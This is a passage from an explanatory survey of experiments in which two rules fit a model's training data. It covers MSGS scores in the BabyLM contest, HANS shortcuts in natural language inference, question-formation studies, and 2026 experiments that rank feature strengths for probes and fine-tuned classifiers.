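All six official scores are higher than their means. If each score were equally likely to fall above or below its mean, this would happen about once in 64 times. *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (Samuel, 2023) describes a weakness in BabyLM that might explain it. The contest used the same examples for validation, where teams compare settings, and for the final test. On most benchmarks this makes scores somewhat too high. On MSGS it could inflate them more, because the test labels follow the linguistic rule, so keeping the settings with the best validation score would select classifiers that happened to follow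 that rule. It is unclear whether this happened with ELC-BERT, and the official run may just have used different settings.

Samuel entered Boot-BERT in the same contest. During its pretraining, one network learns to fill in blanks and to match the internal representations of a second network, a slowly updated average of the first. Boot-BERT's official mean on the ambiguous tasks was −0.22, but when Samuel fine-tuned it 15 times per task, using five seeds at each of three learning rates, the mean was −0.68. Repeated runs lowered the scores of both models, and Boot-BERT's fell further.

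Repeated runs also allow a fairer test of whether more text helps. These are Samuel's means for five kinds of model at the contest's two sizes:

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | −0.64 | −0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| T5 | −0.68 | −0.57 |
| LTG-BERT | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Boot-BERT | −0.77 | −0.68 |

Training on ten times as much text made a clear difference for OPT-125M, a smaller one for T5 and Boot-BERT, and almost none for RoBERTa and LTG-BERT. This is compatible with the 2020 experiment, in which models trained on 10 million and 100 million words both followed the surface rule until they were given between 30 and 100 contrary examples. Because the BabyLM version of MSGS omits inoculation, it cannot measure smaller differences of that kind.

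Charpentier and Samuel also compared ELC-BERT with LTG-BERT, the design it modifies. ELC-BERT's mean score was 0.16 higher, and a statistical test on the score distributions favoured it. But most of the difference comes from the task that opposes the main verb to "the", where ELC-BERT's scores varied so widely across its nine runs. Without that task, the lead shrinks to about 0.04. The repeated runs varied only the fine-tuning, so they do not show whether a second ELC-BERT, pretrained from a different random start, would keep even that lead.

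Small changes to the design had effects of similar size. When Charpentier and Samuel rescaled all layers' outputs to the same length before combining them, the mean rose to −0.13. Another version, which started with equal weights for all layers, fell to −0.38, although it did better on GLUE. They interpreted this fall as a stronger bias towards surface features. But these means have standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.5, and as with ELC-BERT, much of the variation came from the main-verb tasks.

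### Failed controls in the BabyLM averages

The 2020 results left out tasks if a model failed their controls by scoring below 0.7, but the BabyLM averages include them. This matters because several models failed controls in the repeated runs that Charpentier and Samuel report. Of the five models they list that were trained on 100 million words, not counting variants of ELC-BERT, only ELC-BERT passed the control for adjectives, with 0.76. LTG-BERT scored 0.65, RoBERTa 0.57, T5 0.56 and OPT-125M 0.36.

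OPT-125M also scored only 0.14 when it had to detect the word "the". The 2020 rule would therefore have excluded four of its six ambiguous tasks, the three involving "the" and the one other task involving adjectives. OPT-125M's average of −0.44 reflects both preferences between two features and the behaviour of classifiers that could not reliably detect one of them. Yet its mean was −0.55 on the task that set "the" against the main verb, while guessing should give a mean near zero. The model may have used some other property of the sentences that correlated with "the" in that task.

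### High BLiMP scores with a surface preference

A model's BLiMP score is a weak predictor of how it will do on the ambiguous tasks. Among the six models in the comparison of headline scores, RoBERTa-base had the best BLiMP score and the lowest mean on the ambiguous tasks. This is weak evidence on its own because the six models differ in so many ways. Boot-BERT and LTG-BERT are more closely matched, since Samuel based Boot-BERT on LTG-BERT and trained both on the same text.

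In the official results for the 10-million-word track, the small Boot-BERT came first on BLiMP and last on MSGS. This contrast held over repeated fine-tuning runs. The small Boot-BERT scored 82.2% on BLiMP and −0.77 on MSGS, compared with 80.9% and −0.43 for the small LTG-BERT. With 100 million words, Boot-BERT was slightly worse than LTG-BERT on BLiMP (86.3% to 87.2%) and still much worse on MSGS, but better on GLUE.

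Samuel traces most of the gap on MSGS to the main verb, and writes that LTG-BERT reliably prefers this feature. Charpentier and Samuel report less favourable figures for LTG-BERT. Trained on 100 million words, it scored 0.20 when the alternative was word order but −0.72 when it was the word "the". Samuel leaves open which part of Boot-BERT's training causes the gap.

A model can do well on BLiMP and badly on MSGS without contradiction. Pretraining rewards a model for making grammatical sentences more probable, but not for ignoring the word "the" when it is later trained on labels that perfectly match the presence of "the". A high BLiMP score is therefore poor evidence that a classifier built from the same model will use grammar when an easier cue is available. For the same reason, a low MSGS score does not show that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge BLiMP is meant to test.

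### After the 2023 contest

Bazin and colleagues report that the organisers dropped MSGS after the first contest, but give no reason. The 2024 contest included EWoK, which does not test a choice between two rules. GPT-BERT, which won that year, scored 86% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, but it has no official MSGS score to compare with ELC-BERT's. The models discussed here all date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest is Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about 2026 models.

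In their September 2026 retrospective, Bazin and colleagues use the MSGS results in an argument about how children learn syntax. They consider MSGS relevant because a learner that prefers structural rules from early on might learn syntax more reliably. They do not regard it as a test of syntax in the strict sense, because it does not show whether a model has learned a particular construction. Since most models in the 2023 contest scored below zero on the ambiguous tasks, they conclude that a model can hardly acquire a linguistic preference from fewer than 100 million words.

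Bazin and colleagues use this as part of their case against the claim that language models have refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for inborn grammar. They argue that models trained on about as many words as a child encounters still do worse than people on tests of syntax and tend to generalise by surface rules. They add that results from current models do not establish whether inborn grammar is necessary.

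The repeated runs support their reading of the scores. The only exception they mention is ELC-BERT's 0.10, which they call a small linguistic bias, but that bias disappears in the nine-run mean of −0.26. They go too far, though, when they write that language models "systematically" favour surface rules. ELC-BERT favoured the linguistic rule when the main verb competed with word order, with a mean score of 0.44, and the version with rescaled layers averaged 0.65.

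Their explanation based on the amount of text is also doubtful. On the same six tasks, RoBERTa-base and Llama 2 scored −0.37 and −0.24, though both were trained on far more than 100 million words. Either models need something other than more text to form a linguistic preference on these tasks, or fine-tuning affects the scores so much that they are weak evidence about pretraining. The 2020 experiment is better evidence that the amount of text matters, because it compared models of the same design and measured how many contrary examples each one needed.

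These scores are even weaker evidence about how children learn. Warstadt and colleagues did not test people on the MSGS tasks in 2020, so there is no human score for comparison. An adult who saw thousands of sentences labelled 1 whenever they contained "the" might well settle on that rule too. MSGS also measures how a network learns from labelled examples after pretraining, whereas children learn their first language without labelled sentences.

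## Other experiments in which two rules fit the training data

Fine-tuning one pretrained model several times on MSGS can produce classifiers that follow opposite rules. Experiments on other tasks share the basic design of MSGS. Some use ordinary training data instead of generated sentences, and some try to predict which rule a model will learn.

### Shortcuts in judging what a sentence implies

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It has to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. MNLI, a standard collection for this task, has 392,702 training examples. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on it mostly check whether the two sentences share their words. They built a test called HANS around three shortcuts, each a narrower version of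 the one before:

| The premise implies ... | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong | MNLI examples for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors | 2,158 / 261 |
| any unbroken stretch of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced | 1,274 / 72 |
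| any complete phrase or clause in it | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept | 1,004 / 58 |

MNLI is therefore not fully ambiguous, because the broadest shortcut fails on 261 examples, or 11% of those it applies to. But these make up less than 0.1% of the training set, and 133 of them have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label those 133 correctly by learning a second shortcut, that a missing "not" means a contradiction, and keep the first one for everything else.

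HANS has 30,000 examples from 30 templates, and the shortcuts give the wrong answer in half of them. McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three older designs, all trained on MNLI. All four models were nearly always correct when the premise implied the hypothesis, but they mostly scored below 10% when it did not, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 84% on MNLI but 0% on HANS pairs that swap the subject and object, like the one about the doctors and the lawyer.

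Paid online participants scored 76% on a sample of HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The online participants did about equally well on both kinds of answer (75% and 77%), so the shortcuts probably did not cause their errors.

BERT had information about subjects and objects from pretraining, so its failure seems to lie mainly in what it learned to use from MNLI. To test this, McCoy and colleagues enlarged the training set by about 8%, adding 30,000 examples built from the HANS templates. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The other models also did well, except that the one that ignores word order still failed on sentences where word order matters.

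The models could have memorised the 30 templates, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with some templates left out. BERT did well on the left-out sentences that began with adverbs such as "certainly" or "probably", but it scored 0% on left-out passive sentences that implied the hypothesis. The added examples still included many passives that did not imply it, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut from them, which was to treat every passive premise as implying nothing.

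The models in these experiments date from 2019 or earlier, and all learned the task from MNLI. Their scores are weak evidence about current models that answer such questions from a prompt, without training on MNLI.

### One hundred copies of BERT

In a follow-up, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights. Only the starting weights of the added classifier and the order of the training examples differed. These are the percentages of correct answers, and the HANS rows cover only examples on which the shortcut is wrong:

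| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, any sentence made of the premise's words | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| HANS, any unbroken stretch | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, any complete phrase or clause | 3 | 13 | 24 |
| Subject and object swapped (part of the first HANS row) | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Passives (part of the first HANS row) | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The copies agreed closely on MNLI, where two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. Their results varied widely on swapped subjects and objects, but almost all of them failed on passives, so the random choices in fine-tuning mattered much more for some constructions than for others.

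Simply answering "not implied" more often could raise a copy's score here, but this explains little of the variation, because no copy scored below 93% on the matching examples where the shortcut gave the right answer.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that which one a copy reaches depends on chance. They expect more consistent results from models with stronger inductive biases, or from training data that cover more constructions. In the first HANS results, BERT's 0% on swapped subjects and objects came from a single fine-tuning run, and another run might have scored 60%.

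### Turning statements into questions

For most English yes/no questions, moving the auxiliary of the main clause to the front gives the same result as moving the first auxiliary. Tests that compare two finished questions can be easy to pass without either rule, as the bigram experiments showed. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, instead trained networks to produce the question from the statement. The following sentences are invented but follow their design:

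| | Statement | Move the main auxiliary | Move the first auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The parrots do tease the newt that doesn't sing. | Do the parrots tease the newt that doesn't sing? | Do the parrots tease the newt that doesn't sing? |
| Test | The parrots that don't sing do dance. | Do the parrots that don't sing dance? | Don't the parrots that sing do dance? |

The networks had no pretraining and learned from generated sentences with a vocabulary of 75 words. Their training also included copying statements, some of them like the test statement, so that the test would not be their first exposure to this type of sentence. Because the networks often made unrelated errors later in the question, McCoy and colleagues checked only whether the first word of the question was the main auxiliary.

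A second task tested whether a preference for the main auxiliary reflected a general bias towards structure. The networks had to change past-tense sentences to the present tense, for example turning "My zebra by the yaks swam" into "My zebra by the yaks swims". The training sentences were consistent with making the verb agree with either the subject or the nearest noun.

McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of each design. The table gives the median percentage of test sentences on which a network followed the structural rule. SRNs, GRUs and LSTMs are networks that process a sentence word by word, and attention gives them access to the whole statement while they produce the question.

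| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2 | 4 |
| GRU | 1 | 4 |
| GRU with attention based on position | 78 | 0 |
| SRN with attention based on content | 64 | 0 |
| GRU, with brackets marking the phrases | 35 | 0 |
| Tree-shaped network, correct phrase structure | 99 | 94 |
| Tree-shaped network, incorrect phrase structure | 5 | 7 |

Two of the word-by-word designs usually moved the main auxiliary, but neither followed the structural rule in the tense task, so their success with questions must have had some other cause. One possible cause is how easily a network can count word positions. An LSTM can count using memory values that have no upper limit. When McCoy and colleagues limited those values in an LSTM with position-based attention, its score on questions rose from 5% to 43%. Chance also played a large part, since individual copies of the SRN with content-based attention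 scored from 17% to 90%.

Only the tree-shaped network with the correct phrase structure followed the structural rule in both tasks. It could also learn to move the first auxiliary when the training data required this, so it had a bias towards the structural rule but was not restricted to it. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation may require syntactic structure in the architecture, at least for a learner that has only text. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) extended the experiment to transformers trained to convert one sentence into another, and found that they generalised according to word order rather than sentence structure.

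### What pretraining changes

Warstadt and Bowman tested a pretrained model, BERT, on similar rules, and it generalised very differently. It classified questions as acceptable or unacceptable instead of producing them. In the training questions, the main auxiliary was also the last auxiliary in the corresponding statement, but in the test questions it was not. All 20 classifiers labelled both questions correctly in more than 99% of the test pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

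The median was also above 99% on the task with an arbitrary label, the tense of a verb in a subordinate clause. It was 92% for words like "himself", though some classifiers got only about half of those pairs right, and close to 0% for words like "any". Warstadt and Bowman point out that people also misjudge some of the sentences with words like "any", so that task may be a poor example of a human preference for structure.

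They did not fine-tune a network without pretraining for comparison. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that provides part of that comparison. In 2022, Mueller and colleagues found that pretraining gave a structural bias to transformers that convert one sentence into another, while such models followed the word-order rule when trained from scratch.

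BERT had read far more text than any child hears, and most of it was written for adults. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, therefore trained LSTMs and transformers on about 8.5 million words that adults had spoken to children. The networks predicted new utterances better than a 5-gram model did, and did well on many parts of Zorro. Then Yedetore and colleagues tested them on six possible questions for each statement. For "The dog who has seen a boy did try", these are three of the six:

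| Question | How it is formed |
|---|---|
| Did the dog who has seen a boy try? | moves the main auxiliary |
| Did the dog who has seen a boy did try? | copies the main auxiliary to the front |
| Has the dog who has seen a boy try? | copies the first auxiliary to the front, deletes the main one |

The networks most often gave the highest probability to the third kind, which differs from the correct question only in its first word. The correct question was their second-rarest choice. The two kinds that depend only on structure made up 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the transformers', less than the 33% expected from guessing. Children aged three to five also make errors with such questions, but usually of the second kind, which fits the structural rule.

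In another experiment, Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on 10,870 real questions paired with the corresponding statements. Given new statements of the same kind, the networks almost always produced the correct first word of the question. When the two rules predicted different first words, the networks chose the first auxiliary more often than the main one. Pretraining on all the speech to children made the LSTMs somewhat more likely to follow the structural rule and the transformers less likely.

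The pretrained transformers' behaviour also depended on which auxiliaries were in the statement. With some pairs, they usually chose whichever auxiliary came first. With others, they usually chose the same auxiliary regardless of its position, or one that was not in the statement. "Move the first auxiliary" is therefore only a rough description of what they had learned.

Yedetore and colleagues think their results favour the view that learners need a bias towards hierarchical structure, but they do not rule out that another general-purpose learner could succeed. The networks also had no access to meaning, intonation or what a child sees, any of which might help reveal the structure.

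### The training objective

McCoy and colleagues had scored their networks only on the question. Ahuja and colleagues found that a network is more likely to learn the structural rule if it also has to predict the statement. Let the statement and the instruction to form a question have m words in total, and let the whole sequence, including the question, have n. A language model minimises

−Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1, …, n

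whereas training on the question alone sums only over i = m + 1, …, n.

Ahuja and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch with five objectives, on tasks that included English and German questions, passives, and the tense task. Language modelling was the only objective that consistently led to the structural rule. On English questions, transformers trained this way chose the main auxiliary about 76% of the time, averaged over five runs, and some runs reached 100%. GRUs trained as language models also learned the structural rule for questions. This is strong evidence against the earlier conclusion that the architecture itself must contain syntactic structure.

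A model can learn the structural rule without being trained to predict the statement. One alternative kept the left-to-right design of a language model but was trained only on errors in the question. With 12 layers, three of its five runs learned the structural rule perfectly, and the average was 60%. Some versions matched language modelling on German questions and passives. Using a single left-to-right network to both read the statement and write the question may therefore explain part of the effect.

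The rule a network follows can also depend on how long it is trained. The transformers made no errors on ambiguous sentences long before they generalised by structure. Murty and colleagues had reported the same delay in 2023 and called it structural grokking. An experimenter who stops training once the networks make no errors on ambiguous sentences may conclude too early that they generalise by word order.

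To see what happens during the delay, Ahuja and colleagues looked for parts of the network that implement each rule. They switched off some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and left the remaining weights unchanged. After 15,000 of 300,000 training steps, the full network chose the main auxiliary in 30% of the test sentences. With only one set of heads left on, it chose the main auxiliary in 100%. With a different set, it did so in 0% but still handled ambiguous sentences perfectly. The same search failed on networks with random weights, so the search alone did not create the rules.

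Both sets of heads could still be found for most of training, even as the full network moved towards the structural rule. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 disambiguating examples to the 100,000 training examples, they could no longer find heads that followed the word-order rule. The ambiguity of the data seems to keep both rules in the network. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen reported a similar result in 2024 for BERT models fine-tuned on inference between sentences. Different parts of one model did equally well on ordinary examples but very differently on unusual ones.

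### When the structural rule is simpler

"Move the first auxiliary" looks like the simpler rule. Ahuja and colleagues argue that it may not be simpler for a network that has to predict every word, because a description of whole sentences can be shorter if it uses phrases. They tested this on subject-verb agreement by writing grammars by hand and scoring each one as

log P(grammar | data) = log P(grammar) + log P(data | grammar) + constant

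The first term on the right is higher for simpler grammars, meaning those with fewer rules, and the second is higher for grammars that fit the data more closely. The data are sentence types, which are sequences of word classes such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". In all of them, the verb could be agreeing with either the subject or the nearest noun.

| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
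|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases, verb agrees with subject | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Word by word, verb agrees with nearest noun | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of memorised sentence types | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any word class can follow any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 types, the grammar with phrases has the best total. It fits the data slightly worse than the word-by-word grammar but needs 38 rules instead of 63. Transformers trained on these sentences made the verb agree with the subject nearly 100% of the time in conflicting sentences. With 12 types, the last grammar has the best total, and transformers showed no preference, scoring about 50%.

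A rule that made verbs agree with the first noun would also score 100% on the main verbs, and critics found the same weakness in BLiMP. Ahuja and colleagues therefore checked every verb in each sentence. The first-noun rule would get every verb right in only 33% of sentences, and the transformers did much better.

The match between grammars and transformers rests on only two datasets and depends on including the last grammar. With 12 types, the grammar with phrases still beats the word-by-word one, so a learner choosing only between those two should have followed the subject. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation and do not know whether the transformers contain anything like these grammars.

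A lack of variety in the training sentences might explain why Yedetore and colleagues' networks did not learn the structural rule, although they too were trained to predict every word. Utterances to children average about five words, and few contain the kinds of clause that make a grammar with phrases worthwhile. Ahuja and colleagues' training set, by contrast, contained thousands of statements with a clause inside the subject. But they also cite a 2023 experiment by Mueller and Linzen that is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because pretraining on speech to children produced a structural bias from far less text than pretraining on Wikipedia did. The two experiments on speech to children used different kinds of transformer and different training examples for questions, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

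### Ease of extraction and amount of evidence

Lovering and colleagues proposed a more general way to predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use. The prediction depends on how easily a simple classifier can extract each feature from the pretrained model's internal representations and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide. They wanted to explain why researchers find detailed grammatical information in models that ignore it after fine-tuning.

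So BERT can represent who visited whom and still rely on shared words on HANS, if shared words are easier to extract and training on MNLI does little to favor the harder feature.

In 2026, a much larger set of experiments assigned each feature a single number, called its strength. The experimenters took 37 features of short passages, including the language, formality, passive voice, lies, harmful advice and planted strings of random characters. They paired the features in four-cell grids like this one:

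| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | training, label X | test |
| English | test | training, label Y |

A classifier trained on the two marked cells can rely on the language or on the presence of code. If it labels Spanish prose X and English code Y, it has relied on the language. The experimenters built 663 such grids and trained on each twice, the second time on the other two cells. Using mainly Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, they compared the model fine-tuned as a classifier with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal activations of the unchanged model, usually averaged over the whole passage.

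The margin of a contest is the average log-odds in favour of one feature over the two test cells. For language against code it is

D = ½ [log (P(X)/P(Y)) for Spanish prose + log (P(Y)/P(X)) for English code]

A positive margin means the classifier followed the language on average. The strengths s are chosen so that D is as close as possible to s(language) − s(code) across all pairs, much as chess ratings predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If one feature had a strength of 9 and another 4, the predicted margin would be 5, or odds of about 148 to 1.

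To test the strengths, the experimenters left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest, and predicted which feature would win in the omitted pair. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The winners also formed a nearly consistent ranking. When feature A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 98.4% of cases with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes.

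These tests leave out pairs of features, but each feature had already been tested against many others, so the results do not show that one could predict a new feature's strength without testing it against any others.

For probes, though, there is a good reason to expect that one could. Suppose that the language shifts the average activations by a vector a in one direction for Spanish and in the opposite direction for English, and that code and prose do the same with a vector b. Around a midpoint m, the averages for the two training cells are then

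Spanish code: m + a + b

English prose: m − a − b

An idealised probe measures how far a passage lies from m in the direction of the difference between them, a + b. For Spanish prose, which lies at m + a − b, this gives

(a − b) · (a + b) = |a|² − |b|²

The probe follows the language if the language shifts the activations more than code does. A feature's strength is the squared length of its shift. The measured strengths of the probes were close to this pattern.

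Fine-tuned models depended less on these shifts. For example, a planted string influenced them far more than one would expect from its small effect on the average activations. The probe and fine-tuning rankings correlated at only 0.63. Activations at the last position of the prompt predicted the fine-tuning ranking better, with a correlation of 0.85. How easily a feature can be extracted therefore depends on where in the model one measures it.

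Spanish and "leetspeak" (writing 4 for "a" and 3 for "e") were among the strongest features, and lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. The rankings were similar in other models, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. In a 27-billion-parameter model, harmful advice was a stronger feature under fine-tuning, but lying was still weak. Few of the 37 features concern grammar, so the ranking does not show how strong a feature such as subject-verb agreement would be.

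### Limits of a single strength

If each feature has a single strength, it should not matter which pair of cells the classifier trains on. This was usually true, but fine-tuning produced exceptions. A model fine-tuned to distinguish confident, happy passages from hesitant, sad ones learned the mood, but it learned the confidence when the passages were confident and sad against hesitant and happy. The experimenters could not explain what determines such cases.

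When two features were nearly equal in strength, the fine-tuned model often did not consistently follow either one. In about 40% of those runs, the model gave almost every passage the same label, and repeating a run sometimes changed which feature it followed.

Fine-tuned models usually moved towards the intended feature when the prompt named it, for example by telling the model to classify passages by how many figures they contain. Naming the feature had almost no effect on probes. Human participants in such an experiment would normally receive an instruction like this, whereas a classifier in MSGS has only the labels.

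Contrary examples helped with both methods, and their number mattered more than their share of the training data. MSGS can't separate number from share because its training sets are all the same size. But number alone doesn't explain the HANS results, since BERT still relied on its shortcut despite 261 contrary examples in MNLI. Many of those examples fit the shortcut about negation, and the others may have been too varied to point to one alternative rule.

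In a further test, the experimenters trained the classifier on three of the four cells, labelling the third by the weaker feature. The classifier labelled the remaining cell by that feature in 69% of cases. It consistently failed to do so when the original difference in strength was more than about 12.7, and most of those failures involved features such as lying. Adding a whole cell that contradicts the stronger feature is therefore sometimes not enough to make the classifier use the weaker one, perhaps because the model can learn that cell as an exception.

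AI agents carried out most of this work under human direction. The researcher in charge thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but put the chance that the overall picture was right at about 80%. The agreement between different models and methods supports the ranking as a whole more than it supports any single result.

### Ambiguous examples in the prompt

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, and these examples can be ambiguous in the same way as training data. The prompt might contain several Spanish programs labelled X and English essays labelled Y, followed by a Spanish essay for the model to label.

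The 2026 experiments also tested 32 pairs of features by giving the model examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning it. The resulting ranking of features had a correlation of about 0.63 with the ranking from fine-tuning, the same as for probes. But the margins were about six times smaller, and Qwen3-1.7B could barely do the task from examples in a prompt. The result suggests that a feature's strength does not come only from fine-tuning, but a model that handles such prompts well would give more reliable evidence.

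An earlier experiment by Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) tested rules of syntax in this way. Ahuja and colleagues report that the large language models in that experiment differed greatly in whether they generalised by structure from examples in the prompt. The composition of the models' training data explained much of the difference, and models trained on computer code did better. This might be because code has nested structure of its own, but code-trained models can differ from others in many ways.
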